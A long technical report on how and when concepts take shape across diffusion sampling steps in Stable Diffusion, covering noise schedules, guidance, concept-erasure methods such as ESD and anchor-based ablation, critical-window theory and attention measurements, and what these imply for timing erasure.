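# When concepts form during diffusion sampling, and what that means for erasing them

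## How diffusion models make images and how concepts are erased from them

A diffusion model starts from random numbers and turns them into an image by repeatedly estimating which part is noise and removing some of it, often over 30 or 50 steps. In text-to-image models, a written prompt steers this process. Researchers in this field usually test Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model. In *Set You Straight*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the common description that the first steps establish a plausible layout and the middle and late steps refine the details.

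Diffusion models learn from images scraped from the internet, and some of what they learn is unwelcome, such as nudity or the style of a living artist. Concept erasure means changing a model, or its sampling, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. A concept is anything a user can request in a prompt and a test can detect in the image, such as an object, a person's likeness, a style or explicit content. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, also includes abstract notions such as "freedom", which a classifier cannot readily detect. The survey distinguishes erasure, which targets a concept wherever in the training data the model learned it, from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples.

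If a concept forms at particular sampling steps, an erasure method might work best if it acts only at those steps. Judging whether that works requires some knowledge of how sampling works.

### From noise to image

The training procedure takes a clean image x₀, draws Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The timestep t sets the mix of image and noise, from 0 (the clean image) to 1000 (almost pure noise). As t increases, ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0. The factor √ᾱ_t is the signal weight. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise ε, and its loss is the squared distance between ε and its prediction. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) draw t uniformly from the whole range, so a single set of weights learns to work at every noise level.

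Stable Diffusion, which comes out of their work, adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image instead of in its pixels. An encoder first compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, which leaves out detail too fine to see. After denoising, a decoder turns the final latent into a picture. From here on, x₀ and x_t stand for latents.

Sampling runs the mixing in reverse. Many experiments on timing use the DDIM sampler, which Song, Meng and Ermon introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020). At each step it solves the mixing equation for x₀, with the network's prediction ε_θ in place of the true noise:

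x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

It then mixes this guess at the clean image with the same predicted noise, at the next, lower noise level s:

x_s = √ᾱ_s · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

Every pass thus contains a complete guess at the finished picture, which later passes revise. The sampler can also skip timesteps, so a network trained on 1000 of them can sample on only 50. Song and colleagues got good images 10 to 50 times faster this way than with the older procedure.

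### Counting the steps

Papers number the steps in both directions. In this report, a sampling step is one pass of noise removal, and steps are counted from the noisy start, beginning at 0. The timestep t runs the other way, decreasing as sampling proceeds. "Early" means near the start of sampling, when noise is high, and "late" means near the finished image, when noise is low.

Stable Diffusion's noise schedule puts numbers on "early". As Lin, Liu and colleagues give it in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023), timestep t adds noise of variance

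β_t = (√0.00085 · (1 − i) + √0.012 · i)², with i = (t − 1)/999

and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over all timesteps up to t. For a sampler that takes 50 steps of 20 timesteps each, this works out as follows.

| Steps done (of 50) | Timestep t | Signal weight √ᾱ_t | Noise weight √(1 − ᾱ_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 900 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 800 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 700 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
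| 25 | 500 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 35 | 300 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 45 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The image and noise weights become equal near t = 355, after about 32 steps. Halfway through sampling, the latent still contains more noise than image, and after five steps it contains very little of the image. A claim that a concept is present after five steps is therefore about a latent that is mostly noise.

The step counts in the table are for a sampler that starts exactly at t = 1000. Many implementations, including the official DDIM code, start a little lower, but the difference is small enough to ignore. With 50 steps, they visit t = 981, 961 and so on down to 1, so after five steps the latent is at t = 881 and the signal weight is 0.13.

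Lin and colleagues focused on the top row. Because the signal weight is 0.07 at t = 1000, the network is never trained on pure noise. A trace of the picture remains, chiefly its average brightness, and the network learns to use it. Sampling, however, starts from pure noise, whose average is zero. The network treats that zero as information about the picture and produces an image of medium brightness. This is why Stable Diffusion up to version 2.1 could not produce a solid black image when given the prompt "solid black color". Brightness could therefore be set at the first sampling step, before anything recognisable had formed.

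### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). The noise-predicting network takes them in through its cross-attention layers, each of which computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The queries Q come from the network's features of the noisy latent, the keys K and values V come from the prompt, and d is the dimension of each key. For each location in the latent, the network compares the query with every token's key, and the softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one. The location then receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. The prompt is the same at every sampling step, so the keys and values are too, but the queries change with the latent. The same word can therefore contribute a lot at one step and little at another. *Not All Steps Matter* (Bandara, Kumari and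 Cheung, 2026) bases its measure of timing on this variation.

In practice samplers also amplify the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by blanking the condition at random during training. At each sampling step the network can then make two predictions, one for the prompt c and one for an empty prompt ∅. The second is the unconditional prediction. Classifier-free guidance starts from it and overshoots in the direction of the first:

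ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + α · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

The bracket is the direction in which the prompt pulls. With a guidance scale α above 1 the sampler exaggerates that pull, at some cost in variety; 7.5 is a common setting. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so α = 1 + w.)

### Pushing a concept away

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned the bracket against the concept. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, is the starting point for much of the later work, including most of the work on timing. It begins with a statement of what the edited model's distribution should look like. An image should become less likely the more clearly it shows the concept c:

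P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

P(x) is the original model's distribution, P(c|x) the probability that image x carries the label c, and η the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule allows P(x|c)·P(c)/P(x) to stand in for P(c|x). Now take the logarithm and its gradient with respect to x. P(c) does not depend on x, so it drops out:

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η · [∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x)]

For a noisy image, the network's noise prediction estimates just such a gradient, up to a negative factor that depends only on the noise level. The factor is common to every term and cancels. What remains is the training target:

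ε_new(x_t, t, c) ← ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) − η · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

This is the guidance formula with −η where α stood. The target takes the unconditional prediction and subtracts the concept's direction from it.

Training requires the concept's name but no images. The edited model, prompted with c, produces a partly denoised latent. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with c and once with the empty prompt. Each update changes the edited model's weights to bring its prediction for c closer to the combination on the right. Gandikota and colleagues run 1000 such updates. If the unconditional prediction has not changed, a user who then prompts for c with guidance scale α gets the unconditional prediction minus αη times the bracketed term, so guidance pushes the sample away from the concept.

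The ESD loss covers all timesteps, as Li and colleagues point out. Its derivation holds at each noise level separately, so it doesn't establish whether some timesteps matter more than others. That open question motivates step-restricted erasers, which act or train at only some timesteps.

A second choice in ESD is which weights to change. The cross-attention layers respond to words, while other layers draw a car's features whether or not the word "car" is in the prompt. Editing only cross-attention (ESD-x) suits an artist's name, since it leaves other styles mostly alone. Nudity can appear under prompts that never mention it, so editing the other layers (ESD-u) works better there. On 4,703 prompts likely to elicit inappropriate images, the original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts and the ESD-u model produced 134. For ten object classes, the share of images that a classifier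 recognised as the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average. For churches it fell only to 54.2%, because the edited model removed the crosses but still drew the building. Recognition of objects that weren't erased also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Raising η from 1 to 10 removed 92% of the nudity instead of 83%, but reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 34% instead of 7%.

### Redirecting it to an anchor

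Training a model to move away from a concept doesn't specify what should appear instead. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) let the user choose an anchor concept, a harmless concept that replaces the unwanted one. For example, the anchor for "Grumpy Cat" is "cat", and the anchor for "Van Gogh painting" is "painting". They generate pictures of the anchor, add noise to them, and train the model until its noise prediction for "photo of a Grumpy Cat" matches its prediction for "photo of a cat" on the same noisy latent. They had first tried maximising the model's training loss on images of the unwanted concept, but this also degraded closely related concepts.

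Li and colleagues argue that erasers without an anchor can throw the sample off course in the early steps, before it is close to a natural image, and so produce artifacts. Erasers with an anchor depend on people choosing the anchor by intuition. Mapping "cat" to "forest", for example, gave passable results in simple scenes but incoherent ones in complicated scenes. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, find that mapping every concept to the same target, whether a neutral word or an empty prompt, does avoidable damage to other concepts, and they choose a target for each concept individually.

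The two families overlap. When η is 0, ESD's target is the unconditional prediction, so the empty prompt serves as an anchor. A positive η moves the target past that prediction, away from the concept. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) accordingly describes Gandikota's approach as steering towards a null or an anchor concept.

### Changing the weights or changing the sampling

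ESD and Kumari's method both fine-tune, meaning that they train an existing model further. Related methods instead compute an edit to the cross-attention weights in closed form. Other erasers leave the weights unchanged and intervene during sampling. For instance, Safe Latent Diffusion changes the guidance signal when the sample is moving towards the unwanted concept, and SAFREE shifts the prompt's vectors away from a toxic region of the text encoder's space. The operator can easily reverse these methods, but so can anyone else who has the code.

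Sampling-time methods are useful for studying timing because a researcher can switch one on at step 5 and off at step 10 without changing the network's behaviour at any other step, whereas fine-tuned weights are used at every step. A sampling-time method can also change its target during sampling. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one that chooses at each step which unwanted concept to suppress at each location in the image. On a single prompt that asked for both nudity and violence, it assigned 97% of the contested pixels to sexual content at step 0 and 76% of them to violence by step 30.

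### Measures

A leak is an erased concept that still appears in the output. Attack success rate is the share of test prompts, written to defeat an eraser, that still produce the concept; lower is better. For nudity, Bandara and colleagues count a success when the NudeNet detector's score exceeds 0.6. By this measure, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 69.76% on P4D, a standard set of such prompts. FID measures how far a collection of generated images is from a collection of real ones; lower is better. CLIP score uses CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to measure how well an image matches its prompt. Higher is better on prompts unrelated to the erased concept. Some papers also compute CLIP score against the name of the erased concept, where lower is better.

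These numbers are much safer to compare within one paper than between papers. Stable Diffusion's CLIP score on ordinary captions is 0.159 in Gandikota's table and 31.54 in Bandara's, because the two use different scales. The published FID for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion is 18.76, but Gandikota and colleagues got 25.29 when they ran it themselves.

### Four meanings of "when a concept forms"

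Papers that seem to disagree about when a concept forms may be answering different questions.

One relevant time is the step at which the concept becomes readable, meaning that an observer can predict it from the network's state. The observer usually uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input. Readability shows that the state contains information about the concept, but not that the outcome is fixed.

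Another is when the concept is committed, and this is harder to define than it sounds. DDIM adds no fresh randomness along the way, so for a given prompt the initial latent uniquely determines the image, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) notes. By that standard every concept is committed before step 0 has run, which is true and of no use to anyone. A workable definition needs an intervention: run some steps with the prompt, then change or drop it, and see whether the concept still appears. The commitment point is the step after which doing so no longer makes a difference. (Theorists work with a neighbouring idea, the critical window, which is the range of noise levels in which sampling decides between two groups of possible images.)

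An intervention's effect depends on its type as well as its timing. Li and colleagues reversed the sign of the guidance bracket partway through a 50-step run, which is harsher than dropping the prompt. Reversing it after 25 steps altered only fine details. Reversing it after 15 steps changed a person's occupation or gender while keeping the image natural, and doing so after 5 steps wrecked the image's structure. A gentler intervention, such as switching to an empty prompt, would probably stop being able to change the same attributes earlier in the run.

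Bandara and colleagues instead measure when the prompt influences the network most. They give the network two prompts that differ in one word, such as "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a nude woman", and record how much the cross-attention outputs differ at each of 30 steps. A large difference shows that the word strongly influences the network at that step. It doesn't show whether that influence determines what appears in the image, since a small influence at the right step might be enough and a large one might be redundant.

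In practice, we need to know at which steps an eraser must act, and the other answers do not settle this. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran the original model for the first 5 of 50 steps, then used an erased model to finish the image. One erased model, made with a closed-form edit of the cross-attention weights, produced the concept in 4.4% of images when it ran alone from an ordinary prompt, and in 42.7% when it finished what the original model had started. Starting from a latent with a signal weight of about 0.12 was enough to make the concept appear much more often despite the erasure.

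Another of their models, trained by gradient ascent to directly make images of the concept unlikely, let through only 1.1% in the same test. Lu and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing erasers that steer the model around a concept from erasers that destroy its ability to draw it. If they are right, the steps at which an eraser must act depend on the kind of eraser as well as on the concept. The gradient-ascent model was also worse at drawing unrelated concepts, producing recognisable images of them 52.2% of the time, against 75.0% for the closed-form edit.

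## Theory: why some features are settled before others

Theorists explain the order in which an image forms in two ways. The first explanation is based on spatial frequency. Noise hides fine patterns more thoroughly than broad ones, so a denoiser can recover broad patterns first. The second is based on how much groups of images differ. A given amount of noise makes similar images hard to tell apart while leaving very different ones distinguishable, so sampling separates very different groups first. The two explanations often predict the same order, because images that differ greatly tend to differ in their broad layout. However, they can predict different timing for a particular concept, and therefore different steps at which an eraser should act.

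### Frequency and the Wiener filter

An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that cross the picture once to fine ones that repeat every few pixels. In photographs the power of these patterns falls steeply as frequency rises, roughly with its square. Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. If S(ω) is the image's power at frequency ω, in units where the noise has power 1, then at timestep t the ratio of signal to noise at that frequency is

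SNR(ω, t) = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · S(ω)

Under the network's squared-error loss, the best guess is the average of all clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. If the images follow a Gaussian distribution, this average has a simple form. The denoiser takes each noisy wave pattern, corrects for the signal weight, and multiplies it by

H(ω, t) = SNR(ω, t) / (1 + SNR(ω, t))

This rule is called the Wiener filter. H is close to 1 where the signal is much stronger than the noise, so the pattern passes through, and close to 0 where the noise is much stronger, so the pattern disappears from the guess.

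Suppose, for example, that power falls with the square of frequency and that the broadest pattern has 100 times the power of the noise. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, H then takes these values.

| Steps done (of 50) | 1 cycle across the image | 4 cycles | 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | 79% | 19% | 1% |
| 15 | 90% | 36% | 3% |
| 25 | 97% | 71% | 13% |
| 35 | 99% | 90% | 36% |
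| 45 | 100% | 98% | 77% |

After five steps, the model's estimate of the final image is a blur with little beyond the broadest light and dark areas. Fine texture appears in the last third of sampling.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) formalize this as a theorem in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*. They define the emergence time of a frequency as the first moment in sampling when H reaches a threshold, such as one half. Because S(ω) falls with frequency, a finer pattern always has a lower signal-to-noise ratio than a coarser one, so it emerges later, at a lower noise level. They also prove that fine patterns lose their information first as noise increases in the forward process, using the mutual information between a clean pattern and its noisy version, ½ log(1 + SNR).

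The theorem follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions leave out concepts. Zhang and colleagues model the clean image as a stationary Gaussian random field, in which different frequencies vary independently and the statistics are the same everywhere in the picture. This distribution has a single peak, so it has no separate groups of pictures with and without a church. Even a sharp edge needs waves of many frequencies to line up at one place, which independent waves do only by chance. The theorem therefore gives an order for frequencies, but connecting frequencies with concepts takes a further argument. That argument must also hold for the latents that Stable Diffusion denoises, whose spectrum need not match that of photographs.

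### Four clusters

The other explanation starts with groups of images. Suppose a data set has only four images, represented as points in a plane at (8, 1), (8, −1), (−8, 1) and (−8, −1). The horizontal coordinate is a coarse choice between two distant pairs, and the vertical coordinate is a fine choice within a pair. Suppose we then add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to one of the points, and an observer has to guess which point it was.

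The best guess for the coarse side is the sign of the noisy horizontal coordinate. This guess is wrong only if the noise pushes the point more than 8 units toward the other side, so it is right with probability Φ(8/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the fine side, the same reasoning gives Φ(1/s). Dividing a latent by its signal weight gives a clean image plus noise of size s = √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t, so each value of s corresponds to a timestep in Stable Diffusion.

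| Noise s | Timestep t | Coarse side guessed correctly | Fine side guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 893 | 84.1% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 745 | 97.7% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 563 | over 99.9% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 355 | over 99.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 170 | over 99.9% | 97.7% |

At s = 4, the coarse side is nearly certain, while the fine side can be guessed only slightly better than chance. The fine side doesn't become as certain as the coarse side was at s = 4 until the noise is eight times smaller.

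The observer's uncertainty about where a noisy point came from is also uncertainty about where the sampler will end. If the model is perfect and the sampler adds fresh noise as it goes, a run from a given noisy point ends at each of the four images with exactly the probability that the point came from that image. So at s = 4, the run's coarse side is almost always settled, while its fine side is still open.

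Suppose that the right-hand pair is a cat and a dog and the left-hand pair is a car and a truck. The sampler settles cat rather than car before s = 4, and cat rather than dog around s = 1. The time at which "cat" is settled therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with.

This matters for erasure because an eraser always replaces the concept with something else, called the anchor. Redirecting "Grumpy Cat" to "cat" involves a finer contrast than redirecting it to "forest". If timing depends on the contrast, the best steps for an eraser to target could depend on the anchor as well as the concept.

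The example depends on the distance between images, so its coarse direction need not be a broad pattern. The latent for a 512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 numbers. If two otherwise identical images differ by 0.1 in every number, the distance between them is 0.1 × √16,384 = 12.8. At s = 4 the noise in each number is forty times the difference, yet an observer who pools all the numbers identifies the right image 94.5% of the time. The result is the same whether the difference is a uniform shift, the broadest possible pattern, or a checkerboard, the finest. Images within a real group also differ from one another, most of all at low frequencies, so a faint broad difference between groups can be harder to detect than a faint fine one. Fine patterns usually appear late because they usually have little power, but one that covers the whole picture can appear earlier.

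### Symmetry breaking and speciation

Several groups had already analysed this kind of splitting with tools from physics. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) describes sampling as a ball rolling in a landscape that changes shape. Early on, the landscape has one valley, and the ball rolls back to the middle after random pushes to either side. At a critical moment, the middle becomes a ridge with a valley on each side, and a small push then determines which valley the ball enters.

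They solve one case exactly, with two data points at −1 and 1. The valley splits when the signal weight reaches √(√2 − 1), or about 0.64, which Stable Diffusion's schedule reaches after about 30 of 50 steps. In a problem this small, the outcome is settled gradually, and when the valley splits, the sign of the noisy point already matches the outcome 80% of the time.

To look for the same thing in trained models, Raya and Ambrogioni skipped the first part of sampling, starting image generators from ordinary noise at later and later timesteps. They tested five kinds of small image, including handwritten digits and faces. Quality stayed roughly constant up to a point and then fell sharply. They then replaced the ordinary noise with a Gaussian fitted to the training images after noising them to the starting level. On 64-pixel faces with five sampling steps, starting at t = 400 instead of t = 800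 lowered FID from 48.4 to 31.2. The late start also made the faces more varied, whereas the ordinary five-step sampler had overproduced white faces. In these models, a single Gaussian could replace sampling over most of the first half of the noise range.

In the paper's measurements, the landscape between pairs of generated images split much later than the point at which quality fell. The paper infers that real data goes through several splits, an early one that affects the whole distribution and later ones between individual images.

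Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, provide a way to predict the time of a split from the data alone. They call the moment when a run commits to one of two classes "speciation". They calculate the covariance matrix of the images and take its largest eigenvalue Λ, the variance along the direction in which the images differ most. Speciation occurs when noise is about as large as what remains of that variance. Their noising process has signal weight e^(−t), so this gives

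Λ · e^(−2t) = 1

or a signal weight of 1/√Λ. The rule assumes that the main direction of variation is the one that separates the classes.

To test the rule, the researchers run the sampler to some noise level, copy the latent, and continue the two copies with different random noise. Copies made before speciation end in the same class half the time, and those made long after it always do. In a simple Gaussian example, copies made at the predicted moment agree about 77.5% of the time. In the four-cluster example, copies agree equally often when s = 8 for the coarse side and s = 1 for the fine side, so the two ways of locating the split coincide. The researchers then trained models on two classes from each of several image collections and found that the rule predicted the transition well.

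| Images | Numbers per image | Λ | Signal weight at speciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,024 | 7.66 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 16 pixels wide | 768 | 3.05 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | 3,072 | 12.11 | 0.29 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 0.13 |

The two ImageNet rows matter most for erasure. Both compare pandas with seashores, but at the higher resolution the model settles the contrast at half the signal weight. Four times as many numbers carry the difference, so it survives more noise. The timestep at which the same contrast is settled therefore depends on resolution, and a schedule of steps that suits one model may not suit another with a larger latent.

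Biroli and colleagues also describe a later transition, called collapse, after which a run heads towards one particular training image. Collapse occurs in models that have fitted their training data exactly, and the team produced it in experiments by training on as few as 200 images. It would matter for erasing a memorised picture, though probably not for erasing a broad category. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) extends both transitions to models that generate discrete symbols, and finds the same sequence of phases. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate two coupled kinds of data, and finds that the coupling splits speciation into events at different times.

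In all of this work, classes are clusters in space. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2025) instead generates data from a grammar in which a high-level choice produces lower-level choices, which produce the visible symbols. According to *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024), that work shows that a sampler with exact predictions still has a critical window, and that an approximate calculation locates it accurately. Abrupt decisions therefore do not require any particular cluster geometry.

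### What the critical-window theorems guarantee

The physics calculations are precise, but they apply to specific models of data and are not rigorous proofs. Li and Chen set out to prove that critical windows exist for a wider family of data. Their theorem concerns an experiment that anyone can run on an image generator, which is to add noise to a picture, say of a brown cat, and have the model denoise it. With a little noise the result is still a brown cat, and with a lot it could be anything. In between there may be noise levels at which the result is still a cat but could be any colour. When a sampler passes through those levels, it is already settled that the image will show a cat, but not what colour the cat will be.

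In the formal version, the data is a mixture of K sub-populations. The experiment starts from a smaller set of them (brown cats) contained in a larger target set (all cats). Li and Chen measure the difference between distributions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a small error ε, two noise levels matter:

- T_lower is the lowest noise level at which the distance between brown cats and all cats is at most ε.
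- T_upper is the highest noise level at which every sub-population of cats is still at a distance of at least 1 − ε²/2 from every sub-population of other things.

If T_lower is below T_upper, noising to any level between them and then denoising gives approximately the distribution of all cats. The noise must be strong enough to hide the colour, but weak enough that cats can still be distinguished from the rest of the distribution.

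The proof requires each sub-population to be strongly log-concave, which means that it has a single peak and falls away from it at least as fast as some Gaussian. (A category such as "cat" can consist of many such pieces.) It also requires smooth and bounded scores, the gradients that the network estimates, and a model that has learned them perfectly. For Gaussian sub-populations of unit variance, Li and Chen obtain explicit values:

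T_lower = ln w + ln(1/ε)

T_upper = ln Δ − ln 4 − a slowly growing correction

Here w is the largest distance between the centres of the starting and target sub-populations, and Δ is the smallest distance from a target centre to a centre outside the target. Since the signal weight is e^(−t), a contrast between groups a distance D apart settles when that weight is about 1/D. This agrees with the rule from the covariance matrix, where √Λ takes the place of D.

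The guarantee requires Δ to be many times larger than w. Li and Chen illustrate it with two pairs of clusters on a line. The clusters within each pair are 200 apart, and the pairs are nearly 30,000 apart. Categories of real images are seldom so cleanly separated, and the error in the general theorem grows with the dimension of the data.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, remove most of these conditions. Their theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the sub-populations, its error does not grow with dimension, and the proof takes about a page. It covers any sampler that reverses a step-by-step loss of information, including a language model, for which the loss consists of deleting words from the end. The noise must satisfy two conditions: the distance between the starting set and the target set is at most ε, and the distance between the target set and everything else is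 at least 1 − ε². The result then differs from the target distribution by at most

ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the weight of everything outside the target divided by the weight of the target.

In the four-cluster example, the window exists, but the theorem bounds it only loosely. Suppose we start from (8, 1) and the target is the right-hand pair. With ε = 0.2, the conditions hold for noise levels between about 1.9 and 3.9, and the theorem guarantees that the result is within 0.34 of an even split between the two right-hand points. The true distance at s = 3 is about 0.05. With ε = 0.1, no noise level meets both conditions, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

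A window that is narrow in theory can still cover much of a sampling run. Li, Karan and Chen show that, for two Gaussian clusters, the width of the window does not depend on the dimension. With ε = 0.1, however, their formulas put its two ends a factor of 78 apart in signal weight. Calculating the ends exactly reduces this to about ten, but in Stable Diffusion the signal weight rises only about fifteenfold over an entire run. The theorems explain why windows exist and what moves them, but an engineer can't use them to choose the exact step at which to act.

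Both theorems extend to a tree of categories, in which sampling picks a large branch and then smaller ones. Li, Karan and Chen point out that the order of these choices depends on the sampler as well as the data. If the noising process deletes symbols in a chosen order, sampling determines them in the reverse order, whatever they mean. Gaussian noise allows less choice over the order, because it shrinks all distances at the same rate. In the Gaussian mixtures they consider, the tree can't be nearly as deep as a language model's. A run therefore has room for only a few cleanly separated decisions, and many features probably settle at overlapping times.

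### Windows in Stable Diffusion

Li and Chen ran the noise-and-denoise experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of brightly coloured cars, noised each to various points in a 500-step schedule and denoised it again. They used CLIP to label the background, the car's size and the intensity of its colour. The share of pictures that kept their original background fell by 25% between 480 and 490 steps of noise. The share that kept the car's size fell by 15% between 470 and 490, and the share that kept its colour intensity fell mostly between 450 and 470. Sampling runs from high noise to low, so the model settled the background and size first and the colour shortly afterwards.

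Both windows are early in sampling, when the latent is still almost entirely noise. Converted to a 50-step run, the background window falls between the first and second steps, and the colour window between the third and fifth.

In another test, they generated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and checked whether the apparent gender survived added noise. Agreement fell from over 80% to about 50% as the noise increased from 80 to 84 steps, apparently out of 100. That corresponds to roughly steps 8 to 10 of a 50-step run, which is later than for the car's colour but still in the first fifth.

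Each of these small experiments used one prompt, and CLIP had to choose among two or three labels. The labels also impose sharp categories on features that vary continuously. Li and Chen note that an orange car should turn red or yellow at a lower noise level than it turns purple, and that their theorem cannot describe this because it requires well-separated groups. The same limit would apply to how strongly an artist's style is present and how much of a body is exposed.

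### Does the frequency argument confine erasure to late steps?

Zhang and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from theory. Their eraser, Key Step Concept Unlearning (KSCU), fine-tunes a model only on later steps. They present the frequency theorem as proof that interventions "must be strictly isolated to the later generative timesteps". In their account, the details that define a concept are high-frequency, so the Wiener filter suppresses them at early steps and training at those steps cannot affect them. They argue that such training would distort the broad structure of images without removing the concept.

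The weak point is the premise that concepts consist of high-frequency details. Zhang and colleagues refer to "high-frequency semantic details" throughout, but their proof never establishes that a concept's meaning lies in those frequencies. The premise is plausible for brushwork or a pencil texture. But a naked body differs from a clothed one across large areas of the picture, and much of that difference is broad colour and shape. A church has small details such as crosses, but its silhouette would survive heavy blurring, and ESD left that silhouette in place. The choice of test also matters, because a detector such as NudeNet responds to exposed body parts, some of them small. An eraser might pass the test by altering details while the figure stays unclothed.

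Their own sampling experiment counts against the premise. When the prompt "naked woman" was used for the first five of 50 steps and then removed, sampling could still end in explicit nudity. Under the assumptions of the table above, a pattern of 16 cycles would have a weight of 1% at that point, so coarse features probably carried the concept forward.

The argument also has an internal difficulty. KSCU uses ESD's training target, so its updates come from the difference between the model's predictions with and without the concept's name. If a concept consisted only of details that noise had hidden, images with and without it would look the same at that noise level. The two predictions would then be nearly equal, and training at that step would change almost nothing. Training can strongly affect broad structure only if the concept includes some broad structure. The damage that the theory is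 meant to explain therefore suggests that the concept was accessible early.

The training results are mixed. When Zhang and colleagues restricted ESD to the first 70% of steps, image quality collapsed as they predict, with FID rising to 69.7, but the model also removed slightly more nudity than when they trained it on the last 70%. When they restricted KSCU to the first 70%, FID was 15.6, close to the 14.1 of their preferred late setting. If the spectrum alone explained why early training damages images, the damage should have appeared with both methods. Late training may still be the better choice for KSCU, but that is an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the theorem.

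### From when a feature forms to which steps to train

The separation theory suggests intervening at earlier steps for coarse concepts. It doesn't settle the best time to intervene either, but it does suggest that the effect depends on the timing. Raya and Ambrogioni find that small disturbances grow if they occur near the critical moment and fade if they occur well before it. Biroli and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate model at the speciation stage would produce realistic images with the classes in the wrong proportions. That would be close to ideal for an eraser, which aims to reduce one class to zero and keep the images realistic. After this stage, the sample already belongs to the unwanted class, and an eraser has to turn it into something else or spoil it.

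These results describe an unmodified model with accurate predictions. An eraser changes those predictions, so the sampler reaches latents that the original model would seldom have produced. With fine-tuning, an update computed at t = 800 also changes what the network predicts at t = 200, for the erased concept and for others. A critical window can suggest which steps to try for a given concept and anchor, but the side effects of training at those steps depend on how the network shares its weights between noise levels and between concepts, which these theories do not model.

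## What the network's activations reveal at each step

The theories above describe what an ideal sampler could settle at each noise level. Researchers can also examine a trained network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while predicting the noise. They have found traces of the final picture while the latent is still almost entirely noise, in one case during the first step. It is much harder to tell from activations when the picture can no longer change.

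### Attention that settles early

The prompt enters the network through its cross-attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) mapped where in the latent these layers attend to each word of a prompt, and compared the maps with the shapes in the finished image. After 10 of 50 steps the maps already had recognisable shapes, and they approached the final shapes quickly.

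Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, measured how much the cross-attention maps change from one step to the next. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 25 steps on 1,000 captions, and the change fell almost to zero within 5 to 10 steps, which corresponds to 10 to 20 steps of a 50-step run.

They then replaced the prompt with an empty one for part of the run. Removing the prompt after step 10 made no visible difference to their example image, an astronaut riding a horse, and slightly improved FID on a standard set of captions. Withholding it for the first 10 steps gave a worse FID than sampling without any guidance. They concluded that sampling first determines the content from the text and then improves the image, and that cross-attention hardly matters in the second phase. Self-attention, through which locations in the latent exchange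 information, showed the opposite pattern.

To make sampling faster, Liu and colleagues store the cross-attention outputs at a chosen step and reuse them from then on. In SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, doing this after 5 of 25 steps nearly halved the time per image and lowered FID from 24.6 to 22.7.

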